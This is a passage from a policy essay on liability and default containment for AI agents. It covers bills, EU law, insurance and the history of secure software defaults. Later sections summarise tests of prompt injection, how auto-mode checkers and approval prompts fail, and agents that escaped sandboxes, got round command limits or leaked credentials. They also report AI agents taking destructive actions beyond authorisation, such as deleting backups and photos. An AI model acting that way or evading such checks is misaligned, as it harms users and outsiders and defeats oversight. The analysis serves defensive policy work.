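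*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes the bill's separate tests for the companies that develop agents and the people who operate them. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place against it. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases.

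The phrase "reasonable safeguards" could achieve much of what a containment mandate would, because a prosecutor could ask why a developer had left the network open when a limit was available and inexpensive. Unlike a rule on product defaults, the bill could also apply to a laboratory's own tests. But the bill deals only with hacking. An agent that deletes its user's photos has not hacked anyone, and a developer could argue that the same is true of an agent that uses a token it was able to read, as in the PocketOS case. Developers would also have to guess what courts will consider reasonable, and could face criminal penalties if they guess wrong.

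Ohm's proposals to the same hearing would help private victims more directly. LaCasse reports that Ohm suggested letting people sue developers and deployers under the hacking act when an agent carries out a cyberattack, and imposing strict liability for serious physical injuries or deaths. Few of the harms from agents so far have been physical.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Because the clause covers unintended actions, claimants would not have to prove intent. Its effect on containment depends on who counts as the developer. If that means the company that trained the model, Anthropic would pay in a case like PocketOS, even though Cursor decided what the product could access. Anthropic might then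 refuse to supply vendors that ship without containment, which would have much the same effect as a mandate, but through private contracts.

In October, Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. A draft bill from Senator Mark Warner addresses the contract problem instead. FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* explains that providers of certain agents would owe their users duties that no contract could waive, including a duty to act with the care of a prudent person. Providers would also have to keep real-time records that users can review, which would make it easier to prove what an agent did. These duties would not protect third parties, such as a stranger who receives an email from a hijacked agent.

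### Europe's new strict liability

The EU has gone further than Congress. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defects. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. An agent already on sale comes under the new rules if its manufacturer later modifies it substantially, including through an update.

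The directive removes several obstacles that American victims face. A manufacturer can't exclude its liability by contract, and a court can order it to disclose evidence. In technically complex cases, a court may presume a defect or a causal link if the victim shows that it is likely. A court must also presume a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Those requirements could include some under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. A containment mandate would therefore make some European lawsuits easier to win.

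But the directive leaves out most of the losses that agents have caused. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or destroyed data. Property and data used only for work are excluded. In the bug-fix example, the developer could claim for the family photos if there was no free way to restore them. The web shop could not claim for its database, and the car rental companies could not claim for their 30 hours without software. Customers who lost money after a data leak would usually have to rely on other laws, because the directive does not cover purely economic loss.

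The new rules are thus strongest where the market already works best, because someone buying an agent has reason to care about their own photos. The rules also exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This would usually exempt a volunteer project, but not a company that sells a product built on its code.

If a member state misses the deadline, a victim there generally cannot enforce the directive itself against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, but they cannot rewrite that law. *Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined* says that nobody yet knows how courts will apply the rules to particular agent failures.

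### Insurers are both pricing and excluding the risk

Insurance could turn liability into practical requirements, because an insurer that pays for accidents can demand precautions before it sells a policy. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many cyber insurers began requiring customers to use a second login step as well as a password. Similarly, a start-up with few assets might ship its agent in a sandbox because its insurer requires one. This would work reliably only if the law made insurance compulsory, since a company that can't pay large damages has little reason to insure against them.

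Some insurers have begun to sell cover for agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, links its insurance to an audit against its own standard for agents. In the same year, underwriters at Lloyd's of London backed a policy from Armilla that pays when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018.

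Other insurers want to avoid the risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, issued optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. An exclusion gives policyholders some reason to be careful, since they now bear the loss, but it removes the insurer's reason to inspect the product. It also leaves victims with nobody to pay them if the company fails.

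### Objections and replies

Many opponents fear that liability will slow the technology. At the September hearing, Republican senators such as Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China. The concern has some basis in theory, because a vendor might pay for all the harm its agent does while receiving only part of the benefit. For example, a single lawsuit could ruin the developers of an open-source agent that saves a million people an hour each, even though they receive nothing for it. Herbosch includes AI systems that benefit third parties in a short list of special problems.

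This argument supports an exemption for volunteers and perhaps a cap on damages. It is weaker for a laboratory that sells subscriptions, because the laboratory can charge for much of the benefit. Liability also lets a vendor keep any feature that does more good than harm, while a badly written mandate might forbid such a feature. People who worry most about innovation therefore have some reason to prefer liability to a mandate.

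In *The Law and Economics of Software Security*, Robert Hahn and Anne Layne-Farrar make a broader case for caution about intervening in the software market. They found that business users often face fairly strong incentives to protect themselves, and that the available data did not show every kind of security problem to be costly. They recommended that the government start by collecting better data. Microsoft helped to fund their work, which dates from about 2006, before anyone gave software agents full access to a mailbox, but their point about data still holds for agents.

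Litigation is also an expensive way to compensate people. A study for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that campaigns against lawsuits, estimated that claimants received only about 53% of what the American tort system cost in 2020. Supporters of liability can reply that most of its benefit comes from preventing accidents. One large judgment against a vendor could lead every competitor to change its defaults. But until a court rules, vendors have to guess what the law requires, and appeals can take years while agents change every few months.

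The hardest objection to relying on liability is that some harm is spread too widely for individuals to sue over. Suppose a hijacked agent sends a fraudulent email that costs each of 10,000 people $40. The total is $400,000, but nobody will hire a lawyer over $40. A class action, in which one case covers everyone affected, can solve that problem, and so can a lawsuit by an attorney general. Suing in American federal court is harder for people whose data has leaked but who have not yet suffered a concrete harm. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that more than 6,000 people whose credit files wrongly linked them to terrorists could not claim damages because the credit agency had not sent those files to anyone.

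All these lawsuits need a defendant, and the 10,000 recipients would rarely know whose agent was responsible. Mandatory incident reports and better records would help them find out. An inspector can check compliance with a rule about defaults without that information, by installing the product and seeing whether containment is on.

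## What happened when other software got secure defaults?

Secure defaults have usually reduced the attacks they were meant to stop, often by half or more. They worked best when few users already had the protection and the new setting blocked something few users wanted. Containment for AI agents may block things many users want.

The companies in this table changed their defaults without a law requiring it. Most of the figures come from the vendors or from security companies, and none comes from a controlled experiment.

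| Change | Old default | New default | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows XP firewall, 2004 | Off | On | Updated PCs 13 to 15 times less likely to have some common malware |
| Google two-step verification, 2021 | Password only | Password plus a second step | 50% fewer compromised accounts |
| Office macros from the internet, 2022 | A warning with a button to continue | Blocked | About 66% fewer attack campaigns using macros |
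| MongoDB databases, 2015 to 2017 | Open to every network | Open only to the same machine | At least 35,000 open databases in 2015, about 3,100 in 2026 |
| Microsoft Azure storage, 2023 | Users could make files public | Public access blocked for new accounts | Public share fell from 5% to 2.6% |
| Amazon S3 storage, 2023 | Public access blocked only for some new storage | Blocked for all new storage | Public share went from 1.5% to 1.48% |

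### The Windows firewall

In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread by connecting to Windows computers over the internet, without anyone clicking on anything. Windows XP included a firewall that could block such connections, but Microsoft had shipped it turned off. A year later, a free update called Service Pack 2 turned it on. CISA's *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (2004), a US government alert, said the firewall was now on in almost all configurations and warned that the update might interfere with some programs.

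Many people had wrongly thought they were already protected. In an October 2004 study of home computers by AOL and the National Cyber Security Alliance, 63% of participants believed they had a firewall, but scans found one running on only 33% of the PCs, according to ClickZ's *Online Safety*. When AOL/NCSA (2005) repeated the study in 354 homes, 56% had a properly configured firewall. TechNewsWorld reported that AOL linked the increase to Service Pack 2. The samples were small and the two studies may have defined a firewall differently, so the rise of 23 percentage points is a rough estimate.

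Microsoft reported in 2005, based on an internal analysis, that computers with the update were 13 to 15 times less likely to be infected by some of the most common malware. By then it had distributed 218 million copies. The firewall was responsible for only part of this difference, because the update also contained earlier security fixes and, according to Microsoft, reduced the exposure of the Windows service that Blaster had attacked. People who install a big update promptly are probably also more careful in other ways. If their habits alone made them three times less likely to catch malware, the update would still account for a four- to fivefold reduction.

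Some users soon undid the change. Microsoft's *Security Improved…then Destroyed* criticized a 2005 magazine article that advised readers to turn off the firewall service to make Windows start faster.

Attackers also found other ways in. Over 15 months in 2005 and early 2006, Microsoft used its free clean-up tool to remove malware from 5.7 million computers. In a later security report, Microsoft still found lower infection rates on computers with newer service packs, but attackers were increasingly targeting programs that run inside the browser. A firewall that blocks unsolicited connections does little against a malicious web page, because the user's browser requested the page.

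### Two-step verification at Google

Two-step verification requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a tap on a phone. Google had encouraged people to use it for years, but in January 2018 one of its engineers said fewer than 10% of active accounts used it. In 2021 Google began turning it on for people. Fortune (2021) reported that the company planned to enrol 150 million accounts that year and to require the second step from YouTube creators.

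Kim (2022), then Google's director of account security, reported in *Making you safer with 2SV* that Google had reached that number and had seen a 50% fall in compromised accounts "among those users". Kim did not explain how Google measured the fall. The wording suggests that Google compared the same accounts before and after enrolment, but 9to5Google described the figure as a comparison with people who were not enrolled.

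Google began with accounts that were already set up for a second step, such as those with a phone number on file. Their owners may have been more careful than average, and if so, comparing them with everyone else would overstate the benefit. Google also published no absolute numbers. Halving the takeover rate would save 75,000 of the 150 million accounts each year if criminals had been taking over one in 1,000, but only 750 if they had been taking over one in 100,000.

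A second login step doesn't stop every attack. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024), a study by a company that monitors cloud systems, describes two ways attackers got around it on Microsoft 365 accounts. One was a fake login page that passed the victim's details to the real site as the victim typed them. The other was a malicious app that the victim authorised to use the account. Agents get access to a mailbox through the same kind of authorisation.

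### Office macros

A macro is a small program inside a document. Microsoft Office used to disable macros in files from the internet but show a warning with a button to enable them, much like the approval prompts that coding agents show. Criminals sent documents with instructions to click the button, and so many people did that macros became a standard way to deliver malware. In 2022 Microsoft removed the button for these files, so users had to change a file's settings to run its macros.

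Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* measured the result using email attacks that its researchers had analysed by hand. Use of attachments with macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022, while campaigns that used container files, such as compressed archives, or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%. According to Computer Weekly, these percentages reflect a fall in macro campaigns from just under 70 to about 21, and a rise in the alternatives from about 70 to nearly 200. Unless many campaigns used both methods, the total number of these campaigns went up.

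Container files got around the block because Office blocked macros only in files that Windows had marked as coming from the internet. When a criminal put a document inside a container, Windows marked the container but not the document. Other criminals put a shortcut in the container to start the malware without a macro.

The timing makes the 66% figure harder to interpret. Microsoft announced the two parts of its change in October 2021 and February 2022 but began introducing them only in 2022, so some criminals seem to have switched before most users had the block. A single group could also distort the count. In March 2022, for example, the criminals behind the Emotet malware caused a jump in one type of macro attack.

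Even so, the decline lasted. In its own data, IBM saw 93% less spam with malicious macro documents in 2023 than a year earlier. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* found that criminals were trying many techniques and that none had become a reliable standard. They now had to spend time on experiments that macros had made unnecessary. The change also had a drawback for defenders. Wixey, of the security company Sophos, pointed out that archives can be harder for security products to inspect. None of these sources shows how many people's computers were infected before and after, which would be the best measure of success.

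Some legitimate users needed macros. In July 2022 Microsoft withdrew its block on macros after customers complained, then restored it later that month after security experts objected, according to The Record.

### Open databases

By default, some older versions of the database software MongoDB accepted connections from any network and did not require a password. A developer reported the danger in February 2012. In 2015, Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, found nearly 30,000 MongoDB databases open to anyone. Shodan's *It's the Data, Stupid!* traced part of the problem to the old default, which MongoDB still shipped in a release that April.

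The safer default did not quickly reduce the number of exposed MongoDB servers. By December 2015 the number had risen to at least 35,000, and the most common version among them was a recent one with the safer setting. Shodan's *It's Still the Data, Stupid!* concluded that many people were loosening the default, although some may have upgraded the software and kept their old settings file. Rapid7 (2017) found about 56,000 MongoDB servers on the internet in January 2017, and criminals were holding half of them to ransom.

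MongoDB at first applied the safer default to only some of its installation packages, as the company explained in ITPro's *26,000 unsecured MongoDB servers hit by ransomware* (2017). Version 3.6 extended it to all of them, almost six years after the first warning. Users would now have to turn on network access explicitly, according to TNW's *MongoDB 3.6 comes hardened against database ransomware by default* (2017).

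Morag (2026), in *MongoDB Ransom Isn’t Back*, found more than 200,000 MongoDB servers visible on the internet, of which about 3,100 were open without restrictions. That is roughly 90% fewer open servers than in December 2015, but the two searches may have counted differently. The ransom attacks must also have reduced the number, by destroying open databases and frightening the owners of others. *NoSQL Breakdown* describes a search of 67.7 million internet addresses in 2019 and 2020 that still found 12,276 misconfigured databases of several kinds.

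Morag also showed that an unsafe setting can remain in use after the vendor drops it. Developers often download ready-made container images, which package software with its settings. In three months, Morag found 763 images on a public site that opened MongoDB to every network. Two of the projects had more than 15,000 downloads each. People who used these images got the setting chosen by whoever made the image instead of MongoDB's default. The same could happen with agents if a popular setup script turns the sandbox off.

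### Cloud storage

Amazon's S3 service stores files in "buckets". These have always been private by default, but owners could share them, and many did so by mistake (AWS, 2022). In 2018 Amazon added a master setting that blocks public access regardless of other settings. From the start, it was on by default for buckets that people created through Amazon's website, and in April 2023 Amazon turned it on for all new buckets (AWS, 2023).

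Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* found that the share of its customers' buckets covered by a public-access block rose from 52% in October 2022 to 72% a year later, and the figure was 79% in the next study. But the share of buckets that were public hardly moved, from 1.5% in 2023 to 1.48% in 2024, because the block had mostly reached buckets that were private anyway. Some of the public buckets were probably public on purpose, for example to hold images for a website. Others were old. Tafani-Dereeper (2025), in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*, noted that the new default does not cover buckets created before April 2023, and that the use of public-access blocks was levelling off.

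Microsoft made a similar change to its Azure storage service in November 2023, with a clearer effect. The share of storage containers that were public fell from 5% to 2.6% in a year. Azure had more room to improve, since well under half of its containers had public access blocked in 2023. Datadog attributes the drop to the new default, but it had no comparison group, and it acknowledged in the earlier study that its customers were probably more careful than average.

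The two cases suggest that requiring containment by default would make the most difference for products that now ship without limits, such as OpenClaw, and very little for a product like Codex that already has them.

### Why people keep the settings they are given

Datadog's studies are good evidence that people leave a safer option off even when they could turn it on without disruption. Amazon offers two ways for a rented computer to collect its temporary credentials, and the newer way is much harder for an attacker to exploit. In 2024, 70% of these computers had used only the newer way for two weeks, but customers had made it compulsory on only 32%. The owners of the 38% that used only the newer way but didn't require it could have blocked the older way without breaking anything.

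People keep unsafe defaults as well. When a customer sets up an AI service on Azure, Microsoft automatically creates permanent access keys. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that 97% of organisations using the service left this setting alone. Amazon's equivalent service doesn't create such keys in advance, and only 17% of the organisations using it had any in use. The gap is wide, though the two figures measure slightly different things, because an Azure customer can have a key and never use it.

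Similar results appear outside computing. In 2001 the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied the retirement savings plan at a large American company. When the company enrolled new staff automatically, 86% took part, compared with 49% of employees who had to sign up themselves.

Users keep default settings partly because changing them takes effort. To turn on a sandbox, a user has to learn that it exists, judge the risk, find the setting and test whether the agent still works. If five million users each spent ten minutes on this, the total would be more than 800,000 hours. A vendor can do most of the work once, and it knows more because it sees failures across all its customers. Users may also reasonably treat the default as the vendor's recommendation.

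A default can change what criminals do in a way that scattered individual choices cannot. If only one Office user in ten had blocked macros, criminals would have kept sending them to the other nine. Once Microsoft blocked macros by default for nearly everyone, sending them was no longer profitable.

### A pledge without penalties

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has tried to bring about more such changes by persuasion. It launched its Secure by Design campaign in April 2023 and followed it in May 2024 with a voluntary pledge for companies that make business software. The Record's *These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge* lists the seven goals:

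- greater use of a second login step
- no default passwords
- fewer vulnerabilities of entire types
- faster installation of patches by customers
- a public policy for people who report flaws
- more detailed vulnerability reports
- better information for customers about intrusions

Only the first two deal directly with the settings a customer receives, and none requires a sandbox.

CISA counted 68 companies that had signed the pledge at its launch and later more than 250, and Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* put the number at 367 in 2026. But signing commits a company only to a good-faith effort. ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA’s cyber resilience program* noted that the goals are not legally binding and that it was unclear whether companies could choose among them. Six months after the launch, Jack Cable of CISA told The Record that the pledge was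 helping companies make incremental improvements faster, but officials would not remove companies from the pledge if they fell behind.

The evidence of progress comes mainly from the companies themselves. Those that The Record contacted after six months described significant improvements. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* collects the companies' own accounts, with a disclaimer that the agency does not endorse them. It is also hard to know what the companies would have done without the pledge. CISA praises Google, for instance, but Google had begun enrolling people in two-step verification three years before the pledge.

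Companies kept signing the pledge after two of the programme's leaders, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, left CISA in April 2025, but this is weak evidence of better security because signing is free. The pledge may be most useful to large buyers, who can ask a company what it changed after signing, while a person harmed by someone else's agent doesn't get that chance.

### Britain's ban on default passwords

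The United Kingdom imposed a legal duty to address a narrower problem, shared default passwords. Many cameras, routers and other connected devices used to ship with the same password, such as "admin". In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of devices by trying about 60 common username and password combinations, then used the devices to flood websites with traffic. As with the hijacked computers in Varian's example, the owners often noticed nothing, and strangers suffered most of the harm.

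Since 29 April 2024, British law has required makers of consumer devices to give each one a different password or have the buyer set one. Makers must also tell buyers how to report a security problem and how long the device will receive security updates. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

There is much less public evidence on compliance with the British law and its results than on the vendors' own changes. The law is unlikely to cause a sudden fall in attacks, because it doesn't replace the cameras and routers already in people's homes, which may stay in use for a decade. Networks of hijacked devices also span many countries, and the law's effect abroad depends on whether manufacturers make one secure version for everyone or a separate one for Britain.

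The password law is better evidence that a government can write such a rule than that the rule reduces harm. An inspector can test compliance by buying two cameras of the same model and comparing their passwords. A containment rule would be harder to test, because an inspector would have to check files, network access, credentials and connected accounts. The password rule also takes little of the user's time, perhaps a minute to read a sticker or think of a password.

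A legal duty could improve on voluntary changes mainly by making them happen sooner. Windows XP was on sale for almost three years before Microsoft turned on its firewall by default, and Amazon took about five years to extend its block on public access from buckets created on its website to all new buckets. But these vendors chose changes they expected customers to accept. A law would also bind vendors whose products don't work well with the default, so its average results could be worse.

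### Agents need the access that containment limits

The Windows XP firewall blocked incoming connections, which most home users never wanted, and let the user's own programs send anything. Later versions of Windows can also block outgoing connections, but they allow them by default. Microsoft's defaults therefore leave out the kind of blocking that most resembles egress control and is most likely to stop a program from working.

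Containment often has to restrict what the user asked for. A developer who tells an agent to add a payment feature may need it to download a package, read the payment company's documentation and write to a second folder. A strict sandbox could block all three. The 97% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many people would keep an agent's sandbox on, because a spare access key doesn't interrupt anyone's work, while a limit that does so every day gives people a reason to find out how to remove it.

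Office macros are a closer comparison because some businesses needed them, and their complaints led Microsoft to withdraw its default block for a time. Most people never needed to run a macro from a stranger's document, so Microsoft could restore the block without making Office worse for them. Agent vendors could likewise start with the limits that rarely interfere with work. Few tasks require an agent to read the browser's saved passwords or delete files outside the project, but many require it to reach new websites.

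Agents also differ from these cases in that some of the harm they cause is accidental, which favours containment. The macro block lost some of its value because criminals looked for alternatives. An agent that mistakes a photo folder for old build output is not trying to get around a file limit, so a limit that stops the mistake today should still stop it next year. This advantage is smaller when containment blocks a capable agent from its goal, or when an attacker uses prompt injection, because the agent or attacker may look for a way around it.

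Vendors could at least introduce a new default faster than Amazon did. Many agents receive updates every few weeks, so a vendor can change the setting for existing users as well as new ones. But an update that turns on containment could, without warning, stop automated jobs that some existing users have built around the old access. Amazon avoided that problem by leaving existing buckets alone, and accepted that the oldest ones would stay unprotected.

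## How much harm would default containment prevent?

Default containment would stop most attempts to read files outside the task or send data to unknown addresses. It would reduce damage inside the folder where the agent works, but would do little to prevent wrong emails or purchases made through accounts the user connected. Few independent researchers have tested agents with and without containment, and nobody has measured how much harm it prevents in ordinary use. The benefit also depends on how much harm vendors' other defences already prevent.

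### What approval prompts and checkers catch

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Code users accept about 93% of approval prompts, and in August it put the share at 97%. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them, and these figures don't measure how often users approve harmful ones.

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers comes closer to measuring what prompts prevent, because every tester saw a dangerous command. Overall, 13.6% caught it, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Prompts also don't protect people who turn them off, and Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with prompts turned off.

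The company also reports that the checker in Claude Code's auto mode catches about 83% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. That figure comes from 52 real cases at Anthropic, and the checker missed about nine of them. Because the sample is so small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

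A test built around that weakness produced a much worse result. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 128 scenarios with deliberately ambiguous requests, such as to clean up branches without saying which ones. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 dangerous actions. More than a third of the agent's actions never reached the checker, which does not review some kinds of action, such as edits inside the project.

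| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions caught |
|---|---|
| 52 real overeager actions at Anthropic | 83% |
| 1,000 artificial data thefts | 94% |
| The commands shown to the paid testers | 89% |
| Artificial attacks from Apollo Research, a safety company, after Anthropic improved the checker | 93% |
| Deliberately ambiguous requests | 19% |

There is less evidence from real use. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm, so auto mode's checker may not explain the whole difference.

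The figures for prompt injection mainly measure how well the model itself resists attacks. In a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5 to 6% of the time after 100 attempts. Even at the 0.1% rate, someone who plants one hidden instruction where 100,000 agents will read it could expect about 100 successes.

Newer models did better in a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. With the checker off, the average success rate was 0.09%, so the models resisted nearly all attempts without it. Attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded about 19% of the time with full access and 6% with Codex's own checker. If a vendor relies on the model for protection, how well its customers are protected therefore depends heavily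 on which model it uses.

Less than three weeks later, a security researcher published an attack on one of the same Claude models in auto mode. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that three versions of the attack succeeded in a combined 10 of 15 runs. Fifteen runs are too few to estimate a general success rate, but the result shows that tests against a fixed set of attacks can predict little about how a product will handle a new attack designed for it.

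### Lessons from two leaks

Cloud credentials leaked in 24 of 25 runs of Anthropic's February 2026 exercise. The model's own defences had nothing to detect because the user had supplied the instruction, and Anthropic observes that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. Only limits on file access or controls on outbound network traffic would have prevented the leaks, because neither depends on judging anyone's intent.

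Anthropic has since designed auto mode's checker never to approve sending secrets to outsiders, even if the user asks. That rule might catch the same theft today, but only if the checker correctly identifies the secret and classifies the destination. Egress control blocks transfers to any unlisted address, whatever the data.

The leak from Claude Cowork shows the limits of that approach. Files left through an approved address even though the sandbox worked. Anthropic concluded that approving an address gives the agent every function available there, including uploads to a stranger's account. The widely used virtual machine software held up, but the proxy Anthropic had written itself failed.

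*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reproduced the problem in a small test with one model. Without protection, 12 of 36 attack runs caused harm. A sandbox with no network access reduced that to zero, but every legitimate task that needed the network also failed. With an added route for approved uploads, all the legitimate tasks worked again, but 4 of 36 attack runs caused harm. Searching each upload for known secrets cut this to 2. Both runs leaked a secret in a slightly different form from the one the filter was set to catch.

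Capable models have also sometimes got out of sandboxes.

### Reaching outside the task

Containment works best when an agent doesn't need access to the places where it could do harm. A coding agent rarely needs the user's tax returns or a stranger's server, so containment can block access to both without anyone having to judge the agent's motives.

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the best independent comparison. It ran six coding agents on the same model, planted attacks in their tasks and switched one protection at a time on or off. It then checked whether specific harmful effects had occurred, such as a secret arriving at the attacker's server. Limiting network access cut the share of these effects that occurred from 57.1% to 0.8%.

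Limits on which files an agent could change were much less consistent. On average, they cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 95% to 46.9%, but the share fell from 100% to zero in Codex and stayed at 97.5% in Claude Code. One possible reason is that a limit can block one way of reaching a file but miss another. In a related test, an agent that could not run a forbidden program directly ran it through a permitted one.

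Pirch and colleagues compared different products rather than testing one product with and without protections. They tried five attacks on each agent's own files, settings and stored secrets. All five succeeded against OpenClaw, which had no sandbox on by default. Against three similar agents with sandboxes, 2 of 15 attacks succeeded, and the researchers attribute those to small mistakes in how the developers built the protection.

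| Test | Without containment | With containment |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, network limits | 57.1% of harmful effects occurred | 0.8% |
| Zhu and colleagues, file limits | 95% | 46.9% |
| Singh and Srinivasa, sandbox with no network | 12 of 36 runs harmful | 0 of 36 |
| Pirch and colleagues, attacks on files and secrets | 5 of 5 succeeded | 2 of 15 |

These tests used few tasks, and Zhu and colleagues' result for network limits comes from only two. The tests also used models that anyone can download. The best commercial models might have refused more of the attacks, leaving fewer for the limits to stop.

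Tests by people who build containment products can look even more impressive. In *Aegis OS* (2026), all 80 attacks succeeded without the product and none succeeded with it. The developers had designed every attack to work on an unprotected machine, so the success rate without the product was 100% "by construction" and doesn't measure how often an agent would attempt such attacks.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) gives some idea of how often current coding agents cross limits when they have the chance. Dhuri turned off the agents' approval prompts and gave them tasks that included a temptation, such as a powerful access key next to an expired one. In 90 runs behind a filter that the agents could not change, they tried to cross a limit in five, all involving the same agent, and the filter blocked every attempt. In 45 separate runs without the filter, forbidden requests reached the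 service in seven, although the service refused three of them.

Most runs would have ended harmlessly without containment, so a user who turns off the sandbox may see nothing go wrong for months and conclude it was never needed. But across millions of sessions, even a small share of bad runs can cause a lot of harm.

### Damage inside the workspace

An agent has to change files to be useful, so containment can limit the spread of damage but can't prevent all of it. In the bug-fix example, file limits protect the family photos but leave the shop's code exposed. Tighter limits help when the task allows them. Claude Cowork, for instance, can make a folder read-only for the agent, or let it change files there but not delete them.

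*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) measured how much harm agents still cause inside a sandbox. An agent was given 682 programming tasks with a hidden danger, all in containers with no network access. More than 40% of the tasks risked tampering with code or destroying files and data. With no approval step, the agent caused harm in 19.7% of tasks. Claude Code's auto mode, running on other companies' models, reduced this only to 14.8%. The choice of model made a bigger difference. An agent using DeepSeek-V3.2 with no approval step caused harm in 52.7% of tasks.

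Codex's default sandbox would not have prevented most of these harms. As Wu and colleagues point out, Codex's own checker normally reviews only requests to go beyond the workspace, so it would miss most of them too.

Their own system did better by making changes reversible. It saves a copy of the container, runs the command and has a second model check what changed. If the second model rejects the changes, the system restores the copy. Harm fell to 6.7% of tasks. In another test, the danger was hidden inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run, so reading the command would not reveal it. Harm in that test fell to 7.8%, compared with 62.7% under auto mode.

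This method still relies on a model to decide when to restore the copy. Restoring files also cannot bring back data that has left the machine, so the method works best with egress control. Ordinary backups offer some of the same protection, provided the agent cannot delete them. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the backups.

A sandbox does not prevent harm from files that an agent writes inside it and people later use outside it. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) tested eight attacks in which an agent left harmful files for the developer to run. All eight succeeded even though the agent's commands ran in a sandbox, because the developer ran the files outside it. Similarly, a sandbox does not protect customers from a security hole in code the agent wrote once the developer has shipped it.

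### Mistakes through connected accounts

Suppose a user connects a mailbox and asks an agent to follow up on unpaid invoices. The agent misreads a spreadsheet and sends a threatening email to a client who has already paid. A sandbox on the user's laptop would not prevent that mistake, nor would it prevent the agent from ordering 40 printers instead of four.

Pirch and colleagues found this gap in every agent they tested. All four, including the three whose sandboxes had blocked most attacks on files and secrets, sent unauthorised messages to outsiders. Such harm is also hard to spot afterwards. Anthropic notes that when a hidden instruction hijacks an agent through a connected tool, the log records only a successful, authorised action.

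Permission limits can prevent some harm. For example, a vendor could let an agent draft emails but not send them, or cap its spending. But someone who bought the agent to send email will remove that limit right away, and a spending cap high enough for the weekly shopping still allows a fairly expensive mistake.

Approval prompts may be more useful here than they are for coding. Most people can judge whether a letter is going to the right client, even if they can't read a shell command. Claude Code users seem to pay attention when a question is worth their time, since they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of its requests to act. But nobody has yet shown that people would read the fiftieth email as carefully as the first.

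### What changes as personal agents spread

Harm through connected accounts is likely to grow fastest. Personal agents are useful because they can handle someone's messages, calendar and money, whereas coding agents work mostly in files. Pirch and colleagues describe people using OpenClaw and similar agents for tasks ranging from controlling smart-home devices to trading shares. No source has data on harm that would confirm the trend.

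The value of a mandate depends heavily on the mix of harms. The table uses invented numbers for two products that each cause $100 of harm. In this example, containment prevents 90% of the harm outside the task, 30% of the damage inside the workspace and none of the harm through connected accounts.

| Type of harm | Coding agent: harm | Prevented | Personal agent: harm | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
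| Outside the task | $60 | $54 | $20 | $18 |
| Inside the workspace | $30 | $9 | $10 | $3 |
| Through connected accounts | $10 | $0 | $70 | $0 |
| Total | $100 | $63 | $100 | $21 |

The same containment prevents 63% of the coding agent's harm but only 21% of the personal agent's. This is a problem for supporters of a mandate, because the personal agent's emails and messages often harm outsiders, whom market incentives protect least.

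Containment would prevent a smaller share of the harm from personal agents than from coding agents, but it could still prevent a larger amount. Many personal agents run on machines full of private files. If personal agents came to cause five times as much harm as coding agents, containment would prevent $105 of harm from personal agents for every $63 of harm from coding agents.

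## What would default containment cost, and who would pay?

Default containment would probably cost a large vendor very little per user, while a start-up with a few thousand users could spend more on it than the protection is worth. Vendors have to build and maintain a sandbox, and users lose time when it blocks something they need. A law would add testing and paperwork, and it would weaken competition if small vendors left the market. Vendors have described the engineering in detail, but none has published how many users switch containment off, which is the figure that matters most for the total cost.

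### Building a sandbox for Windows

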